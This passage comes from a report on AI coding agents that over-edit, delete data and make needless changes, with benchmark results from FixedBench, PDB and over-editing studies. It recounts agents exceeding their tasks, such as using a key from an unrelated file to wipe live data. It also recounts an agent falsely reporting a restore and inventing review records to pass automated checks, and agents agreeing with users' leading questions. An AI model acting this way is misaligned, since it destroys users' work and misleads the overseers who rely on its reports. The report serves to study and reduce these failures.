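The better reports show that an agent given a limited task can destroy things far outside it, and they describe how this happened. PocketOS's agent took a key from an unrelated file, and Replit's agent had access to live data while it was developing the app. Maintainers can use these details to decide which precautions to take, even if such events are rare.

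Reported cases cannot show how often agents wrongly delete code or data. Calculating a rate requires the total number of tasks in which an agent could have deleted something, and people rarely report the tasks in which nothing went wrong. Researchers can count all of these tasks in controlled tests, and some have measured how often agents make unauthorised deletions.

Some losses are also more likely to be reported than others. An empty database can stop a business within minutes, but a missing feature may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. The shortage of well-documented source code cases could therefore mean either that agents seldom remove features or that people seldom notice and report the removals.

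The number of articles does not indicate the number of incidents either. The AI Incident Database lists two press reports for the Gemini case, and both describe the same Reddit post. *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a later complaint about Google's command-line agent, cites a "documented history of deleting 30,000+ lines of production code". This appears to be the same unverified account, applied to a different product.

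Some widely repeated cases also have little to do with bug repair. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes how Gemini CLI lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, in July 2025 after he asked it to move them to another folder.

### Why an agent's confession does not explain its actions

Several of these cases became famous for what the agent wrote afterwards. When Crane asked for an explanation, the reply included "I violated every principle I was given" and "I guessed instead of verifying". Live Science points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. This conversation contained the safety rules, the destructive command and an angry customer's question. An apology that matches the rules to the command, and reads as if the model remembers its decision, is a likely continuation, whatever led the model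 to produce the command.

Models also tend to agree with the people they are talking to. Lemos's screenshot shows him asking GPT-5.6 to confirm that it had deleted the data by mistake, so a yes is only weak evidence that it had.

Such accounts can vary widely even when they describe the same event, as the Replit case shows. In one message, the agent told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have happened since his last login. In another, it said that it had violated his instruction not to make changes.

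The Gemini agent reported that it had restored the portal, but it had not. According to it-daily, when the developer asked about the invented review records, the agent said it had created them to satisfy automated checks that often run before a release. Finding such checks in the repository would make this explanation possible, but would not show that they were the reason the agent created the records.

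An agent's confession can still help investigators decide what to check. Crane's agent admitted to running a destructive command without permission, and investigators can use the provider's logs and the original request to confirm or refute that, but not to confirm that it "guessed". The useful records for an investigation are those made at the time: the commands the agent ran, the permissions it had and the changes saved in the project's history.

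## Measuring how much a patch changes beyond what the bug needs

Case reports rarely show how far a repair went beyond what the bug required, because nobody has established the smallest repair that would have worked. Researchers avoid this problem by breaking working programs on purpose. If they change `<` to `<=` in a correct function, they know that changing it back is enough, and they can compare a model's patch with that fix.

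The benchmark *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) measures how large a model's edit is compared with the reference fix. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB; Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the edited lines helped to repair a fault.

### Excess edit distance and added complexity

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Zhu, Lim and Kan count these in tokens, units of code such as names, numbers, operators and brackets, so renaming a variable adds the same distance however long its name is. They remove comments and formatting before counting, then divide the distance by the number of tokens in the longer version. The result, *d*, runs from 0 for identical programs to 1 for programs with nothing in common.

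Let *C* be the broken program, *G* the program after the reference repair and *M* the program that the model returns. Then:

excess edit distance = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

Suppose a 40-token function needs two of its tokens replaced. The reference repair has *d*(*G*, *C*) = 2/40 = 0.05. A model makes the same fix but also inserts 60 tokens of input checks, so its output is 100 tokens long and has a distance of 62 from the original. That gives *d*(*M*, *C*) = 62/100 = 0.62 and an excess of 0.57. A model that made only the fix would have an excess of 0.

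The formula compares only the sizes of the two edits. A model that replaced two other tokens and fixed nothing would also have an excess of 0, so Zhu, Lim and Kan calculate it only for repairs that pass the tests. The excess is negative when a model passes the tests with a smaller edit than the reference.

A short patch can still make code harder to follow, for example by adding nested conditions. The second measure therefore uses cognitive complexity, an existing score for how hard a program's control flow is to follow. Broadly, each branch or loop adds a point, and nesting it inside another adds more. Added cognitive complexity is the score of *M* minus the score of *G*.

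To test whether the measures match programmers' judgement, Zhu, Lim and Kan showed three developers 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed its tests, and the developers did not know which models had written them. For each pair, they chose which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. Where the developers had a clear preference, excess edit distance matched their choice in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added cognitive complexity matched it in 72.7% and 69.2% of cases.

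The three developers knew the researchers, who didn't ask them which patch they would rather merge. The study therefore supports using edit distance as a measure of reviewing effort, but it doesn't show that the smaller patch is always the better repair.

### Edit precision and bug recall

Excess edit distance gives one number for a whole patch, while PDB scores each fault separately, so a model that repairs only some of a program's faults gets partial credit.

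Zhu, Chai and colleagues test the model's work on one fault at a time:

1. Start with the reference patch, which repairs every fault.
2. Take out the reference edit for one fault and put in the model's edit for the same fault.
3. Apply the combined patch to the broken program and run the tests.
4. If they pass, credit the model with repairing that fault.
5. Repeat for each of the other faults.

Bug recall is the share of faults that the model repaired. Edit precision is the share of its edited lines that were needed to repair them. For a program with *k* faults, let *f*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the tests pass for fault *i* and 0 if they fail. Let *L* be the number of lines the model edited anywhere in the program, and *n*<sub>i</sub> the number of lines credited for fault *i*:

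recall = (*f*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f*<sub>k</sub>) / *k*

precision = (*f*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f*<sub>k</sub>*n*<sub>k</sub>) / *L*

Suppose a program has two one-line faults, and a model edits four lines. It repairs one fault, edits the other incorrectly and rewrites two lines that worked. Its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/4.

To find *n*<sub>i</sub>, PDB searches for the smallest part of the model's edit that still repairs the fault. It then caps the credit at the length of the reference edit plus a tolerance. If a repair needs two lines where the reference needs one, its precision is 1/2 with zero tolerance and 1 with a tolerance of one line. A model can therefore use a slightly longer repair without penalty, but lines the repair doesn't need still earn no credit.

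### Scoring the coupon patches

The checkout program that crashed on an unknown coupon is an example of what these scores fail to measure. It has one fault, and patch A, the correct one-line repair, can serve as the reference. Patch D is patch A plus eleven more lines, and patch B removes all discounts.

The scores depend on which of the model's edits count as part of its attempt to fix the bug. The simplest assumption is that all of them count, because there is only one bug. Under that assumption, B gets full marks, since the shop's tests never use a valid coupon.

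PDB's appendix sets stricter conditions. It matches a model's edit to a reference edit if at least one of these holds:

- Both make the same change to the same line.
- The model's edited block covers the line where the reference edit starts.
- The lines before and after the two edits match.
- Both are single-line edits with identical text, even if they are in different places.

On a plain reading of these rules, B's edit on line 6 does not match A's on line 3, so B gets no credit. The table shows the zero-tolerance scores for the three patches and for two other one-line patches that also pass the shop's tests.

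| Patch | Lines edited | Precision and recall if every edit counts | Precision and recall under PDB's rules | Valid coupons still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `RATES.get(coupon, 0)` on line 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| D: A plus eleven lines | 12 | 1/12 and 1 | 1/12 and 1 | Yes |
| B: `if False:` on line 6 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | No |
| `return 0` on line 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | No |
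| `if coupon in RATES:` on line 6 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Yes |

PDB's rules reject B only because its edit is in the wrong place. Changing line 3 to `return 0` removes the discounts just as completely as B does, but gets full marks. The last patch in the table correctly fixes the bug by skipping the discount for unknown coupons, but gets no marks because its edit is on line 6.

Excess edit distance has the same weakness. Patch A, the correct repair, takes six token edits and B takes one, so B's excess is negative and B looks more careful than A. A small edit can still remove a feature, and these measures show the loss only if a test catches it. They are useful for comparing patches that keep the program's other behaviour, as A and D do.

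### How far models over-edit by default

Zhu, Lim and Kan built their benchmark from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with solutions and tests. They made one or two small changes to each solution, chosen from a fixed list that included swapping a comparison operator, shifting a list index by one and reversing a sort. They kept a changed program only if it failed its tests.

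The functions average 10.4 executable lines. Half of the reference repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines. Zhu, Lim and Kan avoided using a language model to write the faults because they wanted to control the size and location of each one.

Each model received the task description and the broken function with the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The results below are for models without extended reasoning, the step-by-step working some models produce before answering.

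| Model | Passes the tests | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.33 | 1.56 |

Over 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195. The word "complete" in the request may account for some of this, since it could suggest that something is missing. Adding a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average to 0.131.

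Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate in the table and the smallest excess, so a model can repair a function reliably without rewriting it. GPT-5.5 passed four tasks in five, but its excess was about four times as large. Models also differed on a single task. Zhu, Lim and Kan ran 20 models five times each on the function with the off-by-one error that GPT-5.4 had repaired by inserting 60 lines. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

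Reasoning did not reliably reduce excess changes. On tasks that a model solved both with and without it, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 added considerably more complexity with reasoning than without.

Larger models did not consistently make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, pass rates generally rose with size, but the excess edit distance of successful repairs increased from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

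### What the oversized repairs contain

To study the causes more closely, Zhu, Lim and Kan expanded the 400 problems to 2,000 broken programs and collected 10,000 repairs from five models. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests. About a third of the passing repairs were no larger than the reference, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less, but 530 (6.5%) had an excess of at least 0.5.

Some faults led to much larger edits than others. Errors in slice bounds, which determine what part of a list the program takes, produced an average excess of 0.353, followed by list indexing at 0.244 and sort order at 0.239. Models repaired 87.4% of the slice errors, the highest pass rate among the fault types associated with over-editing, so difficulty does not explain this ranking. Zhu, Lim and Kan suggest that such faults are ambiguous. A wrong index can look like a missing safety check, so the model adds one and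 may then treat the surrounding code as faulty too.

They then had GPT-5.5 define the main types of over-editing and label the 530 largest repairs. A repair could have several labels.

| Pattern | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | One condition needed correcting. GPT-5.5 added JSON parsing and handling for several other kinds of input. |
| Solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with explicit dictionaries and loops. |
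| Changing outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote a single JSON array where the original wrote one record per line. |
| Adding features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added a curve, average lines, a legend and a grid to a plot. |
| Adding backup resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 inserted a fixed list of common words in case the usual one was unavailable. |

The third pattern is the most worrying for users. The repair passed its tests, but another program that reads the file line by line would fail on the JSON array. So about a third of the largest repairs changed behaviour that somebody might rely on.

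That figure is also the least certain of the five. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs itself, so Zhu, Lim and Kan had five models label a separate sample of 500 repairs with their sources hidden. The labels agreed well on four of the patterns but only moderately on changed outputs and side effects.

### Precision scores on PDB

Zhu, Chai and colleagues used BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic problems. Three language models inserted single-line faults into correct solutions, and the researchers kept the faults that made the tests fail. They then combined up to four faults in one program, at least three lines apart so that the repairs would not interfere with each other.

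This produced 7,591 broken programs. They removed 1,840 on which at least seven of nine models had perfect scores, which left a hard set of 5,751. Unlike the default request in the over-editing benchmark, PDB's prompt told every model to make minimal edits. These are six of the nine results on the hard set:

| Model | Passes the tests | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
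| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.0% | 51.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass almost equally often, but about 60% of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex edits receive no credit, compared with 28% for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking has the highest pass rate of the nine models but the second-lowest precision.

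The hard set somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the filter removed programs that most models had repaired precisely. On all 7,591 programs, GPT-5.1-Codex reached 50.3% precision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 78.1%. The models ranked in the same order as on the hard set.

GPT-5.1-Codex has a lower recall than its pass rate, even though a program that passes every test has no detectable fault left and should have a recall of 1. This happens because the matching procedure fails to match a fault when a model rewrites the code around it. Zhu, Chai and colleagues found that 16.5% of passing repairs had a recall below 1. In a sample of these that they inspected by hand, 70% were working programs that the model had rewritten too heavily for the procedure to match, and another 20% had a fault with more than one minimal repair.

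Precision was more reliable in the same inspection. Among passing repairs with imperfect precision, two-thirds had changed blocks of code that were already correct, and 7.8% had regenerated the whole solution. Only 1.9% scored lower for fixing a real bug in the original solution. But 13.7% were correct repairs that were just longer than the reference, and whether those count as overreach is debatable.

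A model may rewrite code because it saw the original solution in training and reproduces it instead of editing the broken version. The researchers tested this by rewording the solutions before inserting faults. Average precision rose from 73.0% to about 76%, which suggests that memorised solutions explain only a small part of the over-editing.

Giving models more attempts did not make their edits more precise. On 500 of the programs, Zhu, Chai and colleagues allowed up to three tries, showing the model either its failed attempts alone or those attempts plus the tests and error messages. Pass rates and recall went up, but precision generally stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, which had access to the tests, reached only about 50% precision. Feedback had a similar effect on the agents that repaired kernel crashes.

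Single-line faults in short programs are an artificial test, so Zhu, Chai and colleagues ran two others. On 256 longer programs that they made with faults of two to four lines, GPT-5.1-Codex had a 77.0% pass rate and 27.9% precision, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 64.8% pass rate and 65.9% precision. On 40 programs from DebugBench, an existing debugging benchmark that people had checked, GPT-5.1-Codex did better, with a 90.0% pass rate and 61.9% precision, but it was still the least precise of the three models tested.

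The benchmark's project page adds 228 faults from full software repositories and reports that high pass rates still do not guarantee high precision. The page describes these faults as real-world bugs from SWE-bench, but a later paper that uses them attributes them to SWE-smith, a collection made largely by inserting faults into real projects. If the later paper is right, the faults test repair in larger codebases more than repair of naturally occurring bugs.

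### Scores for newer models

The later paper, *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about training models to make smaller repairs, but it also tests several newer models on 1,205 programs from PDB's single-line set, again with a prompt that asks for minimal edits.

| Model | Passes the tests | Edit precision | Bug recall | Average lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% | 4.1 |
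| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.0% | 53.5% | 82.5% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.1% | 57.8% | 80.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 75.3% | 55.3% | 78.2% | 5.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass rate, but almost four in ten of its edited lines earned no credit. A higher pass rate still did not always come with higher precision. GLM-5.2 passed 70.8% of the programs with 65.0% precision, while Qwen3.8-Max passed about 83% with 56% precision.

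It is hard to say how much models have improved since the first PDB results. The closest comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol is GPT-5.1-Codex, which had 50.3% precision on the unfiltered set. This suggests that OpenAI's models have become more precise, but the two models' figures come from different selections of programs. Zhan and colleagues also report no results for Claude or Gemini models, which were the most precise in the original tests.

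They also made one measurement on whole projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained version of Qwen3.6-27B resolved 67.9% of the issues, and its successful patches changed on average 62% more lines than the developers' patches. Some of that excess may be the added tests and documentation that Goel and colleagues found, which a line count can't separate from unneeded rewriting.

### Whether a smaller repair is a better one

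The main argument for small repairs is that every changed line takes time to review and may break something. In PDB, Zhu, Chai and colleagues inspected repairs that contained some correct edits but failed the tests. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every original fault but also introduced a new one, so the program would have worked if the model had made only the necessary edits.

But some large repairs are reasonable. Zhu, Lim and Kan had one person audit 100 passing repairs with high excess edit distance, without showing which model had written them. The auditor found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative repairs, and found the other four unclear. Even on this benchmark, which was designed so that a tiny repair always exists, rejecting patches on size alone would discard some reasonable fixes.

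Size is also a poor guide to whether a repair works. When Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 repairs per program from two small Qwen models, smaller edits were only slightly more likely to pass the tests (correlations of 0.13 and 0.14). An edit can be small because the model missed the fault, which partly explains the weak relationship.

The strongest objection is that a patch can score badly for fixing a bug's cause everywhere it occurs. Suppose the shop's receipt and refund code also looks up coupons with `RATES[coupon]`, but the bug report mentions only the checkout. Changing only the checkout line resolves the report, but the next refund with an expired coupon still crashes. A better repair changes all three lookups. If the reference patch contains only the checkout line, this repair gets a precision of 1/3 with zero tolerance, because the tests pass without the other two edits. If the developers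 had changed all three lines, the same repair would match the reference exactly, and the checkout-only patch would have a negative excess.

The scores therefore depend on which problem the reference patch fixes. This causes little trouble when researchers insert the fault themselves, because they know its cause and full extent. A real bug report often describes only a symptom, and the shortest patch may only hide that symptom, like the kernel patches that returned early to avoid a crash.

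Zhu, Lim and Kan apply their claim only to local repairs, excluding refactoring and new features, where a broad rewrite may be intended. For local repairs, the evidence favours the smaller patch when both patches remove the cause and preserve the program's other behaviour. In the shop example, that means choosing patch A over patch D. The evidence gives no reason to choose the checkout-only patch over the one that also fixes receipts and refunds.

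## Deciding whether the code needs a change at all

A coding agent should check that the reported fault exists before changing anything, since many reports, such as stale or duplicate ones, need no new code. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) sorts a sample of invalid reports into seven categories. In five of them, every report already contained a solution that required no code change, though this is partly because the categories depend on the kind of solution.

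### Giving agents bugs that are already fixed

FixedBench, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, measures whether agents notice that a bug has already been fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues picked 200 problems at random from SWE-bench Verified, committed the developers' fix to each repository, and gave the agent the original issue. In the shop example, this would mean sending an agent the complaint about expired coupons after applying patch A.

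An agent counts as abstaining if its patch is empty after changes to tests, comments and documentation are removed. It can add a regression test without penalty, but changing a single line of other code counts as a failure, even if the change doesn't affect what the program does.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex CLI, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. Depending on the model, agents made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The conditions were favourable because the tests were ready to run and the fix was the latest commit in the project's history. When they removed the history and the prepared environment, Sonnet 4.6's abstention rate fell from 65.0% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 60.5% to 52.5%. Adding the developers' test for the fixed bug raised the rates only to 72.7% and 70.0%.

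Two smaller or less formal tests gave similar or worse results. ETH SRI Lab, the group behind FixedBench, reports in a blog post that on 235 tasks, some from less well-known projects, Claude models and GLM-5 abstained about half the time and most other models less than 30% of the time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on ten bugs that had already been fixed, and the models submitted a patch in 60% to 90% of runs. Mehta counted any non-empty patch as a failure, apparently including one that only added a test.

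Gloaguen and colleagues use the term "action bias" for agents' tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right. They suspect it comes from training mostly on tasks that require a change, but their experiments do not test that explanation.

### What agents do before an unnecessary edit

To find out why agents edit code that is already fixed, Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run, based on the agent's commands and their output.

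| What the agent did | Runs where it left the code alone | Runs with an unnecessary edit |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the project's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Recognised that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

Most of the unnecessary edits came from agents that never found out the bug was gone. In one example from ETH SRI Lab, GPT-5.4 mini received a stale bug report about how Django, a web framework, starts a database's command-line client. It immediately changed the code, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and submitted the change anyway.

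But in about a quarter of the runs with an unnecessary edit, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed and still changed something. In 87.1% of these runs, it changed code unrelated to the issue. In another of the lab's examples, GLM-5 found the commit that had fixed the bug, then changed code elsewhere to fix a different bug that didn't exist.

The labels are imperfect. On 50 runs that people also labelled, 80.5% of the model's labels were right, and the model found 75.0% of the behaviours people had marked. The table also doesn't show that checking the history causes an agent to abstain, because some fixes may be easier to recognise than others. The researchers' experiment with different prompts is better evidence on that point.

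### Telling the agent that it may stop

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts on the same fixed bugs.

| Prompt | Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 abstains | GPT-5.4 mini abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the issue. If it is absent, report that and change nothing. Otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

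Asking the agent to reproduce the bug did not raise Sonnet 4.6's abstention rate and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's. It did help Sonnet recognise that the bug was gone, which happened in 79.5% of runs, almost as often as with the "abstain or fix" prompt (81.0%). But Sonnet left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs with the "reproduce" prompt, compared with 80.5% with "abstain or fix".

The "abstain or fix" prompt makes it clear that changing nothing is an acceptable result. The "reproduce" prompt still ends with an instruction to fix the issue, so an agent that follows it literally has to edit something.

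Allowing agents to stop did not make them give up on real bugs. On the ordinary version of SWE-bench Verified, where the bug is still present, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.0% of problems with the bug report alone and 72.5% with the "abstain or fix" prompt. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 60.8% to 65.5%. The prompt also worked without the project's history or a prepared environment, with abstention rates of 72.9% and 85.0%.

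More reasoning did not improve results as much as the better prompt did. With the bug report alone, GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate rose from 61.5% at low reasoning effort to 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error of about seven points. In the main comparison, the rate at the highest setting was 60.5%, so two measurements of the same setting differed by more than the apparent gain from extra reasoning.

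### When the earlier fix was wrong

An agent that is allowed to leave code unchanged can also do so when the code still needs work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 problems where they had already applied an incorrect patch from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. These patches failed the developers' tests, so the correct response was to continue the repair.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 abstains | Sonnet 4.6 fixes the bug | GPT-5.4 mini abstains | GPT-5.4 mini fixes the bug |
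|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 70.7% | 8.7% | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| Abstain or fix | 81.3% | 6.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% |

Even when given only the bug report, with no permission to abstain, both models left this broken code unchanged more often than they had left correct code unchanged. The problems were also hard, as the two models solved only 27.3% and 24.4% of them when the code did not include the incorrect patch.

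The "abstain or fix" prompt raised the rate of wrong abstentions by 11 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 16 for GPT-5.4 mini. The share of bugs they fixed fell by less than three points, because most of the edits it prevented would have failed anyway. More seriously, a maintainer may believe the agent's report and close an issue that is still unresolved.

The coupon example shows how a reproduction can mislead an agent. Suppose an earlier repair applied patch B, which disables all discounts. An agent that runs `total([10, 20], "EXPIRED")` gets 30, the expected price, and concludes that the bug is gone. It would notice the lost discounts only if it also tried a valid coupon.

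### How often unnecessary edits break working code

FixedBench measures how often agents edit correct code but not how often they break it. Zhan and colleagues measured both on 1,512 correct programs from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. Their standard prompt asks for minimal edits but wrongly labels the program as buggy. They also tried a version of "abstain or fix" on some of the models. The table shows the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models before the researchers trained them to make smaller repairs.

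| Model | Unchanged, standard prompt | Broken, standard prompt | Unchanged, abstain or fix | Broken, abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 9.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0% | 13.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.7% | 21.5% | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 22.1% | 17.9% | 48.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 15.5% | 75.5% | 7.1% |
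| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 18.7% | 71.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6% | 19.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the most careful model under the standard prompt, changed more than half of the correct programs. About 18% of the programs it changed then failed their tests, compared with about 36% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The "abstain or fix" prompt reduced the damage by making models edit less often, but the edits they still made were no less likely to break a program. With that prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed 26% of the programs and broke about 38% of the ones it changed.

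Unnecessary edits also do damage in full projects. When Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B repositories from SWE-bench Verified with the fix already applied, the model broke 11.0% of them.

Models that reasoned for longer on the correct programs were more likely to leave them unchanged. Qwen3.5-9B returned 55% of programs unchanged when it used its entire reasoning allowance, but only 18% when it stopped sooner. Zhan and colleagues explain that a model that stops early has usually mistaken correct code for a bug. A larger allowance would not necessarily lead to fewer unnecessary changes, and the results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that the effect would be small.

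### Screening bugs and patches at Google

Google has also tested abstention, but to spare developers from reviewing patches that are unlikely to be right. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) assume that every bug needs a code change and try to predict whether their agent can make it.

Before the repair, a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report and predicts success or failure. The agent attempts the bug only if the model gives "success" a probability of at least 0.5. Five guidelines in the prompt favour reports that:

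- describe the problem and the required change clearly
- point to the relevant code
- call for a small, local fix
- explain how to reproduce the fault
- contain all the information the agent needs.

After the repair, the system discards patches that don't build or that break existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report and the original files to write a specification of what a correct fix should do, and judges the patch against it. The system can accept every patch with a positive verdict, or only those with the highest confidence scores.

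The main test used 174 bugs reported by Google's developers. The agent made 20 attempts at each, and a patch counted as successful if it passed a reproduction test that the agent had not seen.

| Filtering | Bugs with a patch to review | Average success rate of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Screening of bug reports | 39 | 21% |
| Screening, then a positive verdict on the patch | 33 | 29% |
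| Screening, then the top quarter of confidence scores | 25 | 35% |
| Screening, then the top tenth of confidence scores | 12 | 53% |

With the strictest filter, a developer can expect about one in two patches to be correct instead of one in nine, but sees patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs.

The system also discards many bugs that the agent could have fixed. Without screening, the agent produced at least one successful patch for 47 bugs (27%). The published percentages imply that only about 17 of those 47 passed the screening. The check on patches also rejects some correct ones. A developer would be shown a single correct patch 54% of the time if the check used the positive verdict, and 36% of the time if it required a score in the top quarter.

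Cambronero and colleagues also tested the patch check alone on bugs reported by software. The strictest setting raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62% for 198 crashes caused by a Java program trying to use a missing object, and from 50% to 62% for 50 faults found by sanitizers (tools that detect errors such as misuse of memory). These reports came with a reproduction test, and a developer who reviewed four patches that passed it would find at least one acceptable patch 74% of the time. With a good reproduction test, reviewing a few more patches can therefore help more than having a second model judge them.

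One patch that the system wrongly accepted clearly went too far. The report was a request to show numbers without a decimal point in one situation. The developers added an option for that situation, but the agent changed a shared constant, which removed the decimal point everywhere. The specification had not limited the change to the situation in the report, so the model that checked the patch against it found no problem.

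Google's screening cannot replace a check for whether the bug still exists. The screening model's only input is the report, so it cannot detect that a later commit fixed the problem. A clear, detailed report of a bug that is already fixed would probably pass.

### A procedure for checking before editing

A maintainer can have the agent investigate a request before it edits anything. LogicStar tried a read-only investigation on 19 requests, according to a summary published alongside its *Beyond SWE-bench* (2026). The agent approved 9 of the 10 changes that the projects wanted and held back 7 of the 9 that they had declined. The test was small and run by a company that sells coding-agent software, but a read-only stage takes little effort and cannot damage the code.

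1. **Reproduce the fault.** Run the reported input on the current code before making any edit. Then try similar inputs that should work, such as a valid coupon, in case an earlier patch only hid the fault.
2. **Check the history.** Look for commits that mention the issue or change the code involved since the reporter saw the bug. Treat an apparent fix as something to test, because it may be incomplete.
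3. **Record the failing input.** If the fault appears, save the input as a test. If it doesn't, ask the reporter for a case that fails. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents edited the code after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When they first recorded which claims about the code they had tested, this fell to 23% to 50%, and a version of the method still acted on all 11 valid bug reports. A failing test mainly helps the agent decide whether to edit. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write one before repairing real bugs, its success rate stayed at 44%.
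4. **Accept an empty patch as a success.** Say in the prompt that the agent should change nothing if the fault is absent, and ask it to list the inputs it ran and any commit that seems to have fixed the bug. A maintainer can then check the evidence before closing the issue. Don't measure the agent by how many patches it submits: in Mehta's main test, GPT-5 submitted one in every run, and more than half were wrong.

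## Deciding whether code should be removed or kept

Once an agent has confirmed a fault, it may have to choose between deleting the code responsible and working around it. The deletion patches and lost databases described earlier suggest that agents delete too readily, but Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, found that in ordinary repairs, models often keep code that the developers' own fix removed. They use the term "deletion avoidance" for keeping code that the intended change requires removing. The term describes the patch, not why the model wrote it that way.

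### How many of the developers' deletions models make

Ebrahimi and colleagues examined patches from five models on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all produced with the OpenHands harness. In 377 of the 500 problems, the developers' fix removes at least one line of non-test code rather than moving it within the same function, class or module. The main comparison covers the 197 of these problems that all five models solved.

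Let *G* be the set of lines that the developers deleted and *M* the set that the model deleted. Then:

deletion recall = |*G* ∩ *M*| / |*G*|

If the developers deleted four lines and a model deleted three of them, its recall is 3/4, whatever else it deleted. Deleting an identical line somewhere else doesn't count. The researchers average recall over problems, so a 20-line deletion has the same weight as a one-line deletion.

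Average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, so patches that passed all the tests still left in place, on average, 28% to 35% of the code that developers had deleted. On 57 problems that all five models failed, recall was 20% to 30%.

The models missed many of the developers' deletions on a minority of problems, which lowered their average recall. Every model's median recall was 100%, so each made all of the developers' deletions on at least half of the solved problems. On the worst quarter, recall was at most 20% for the lowest-scoring model and at most 39% for the highest.

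The models also deleted lines that the developers had kept. On an average solved problem, 66% to 74% of a model's deletions matched the developers'. The models therefore probably left out some of the developers' deletions because they solved the problem in another way.

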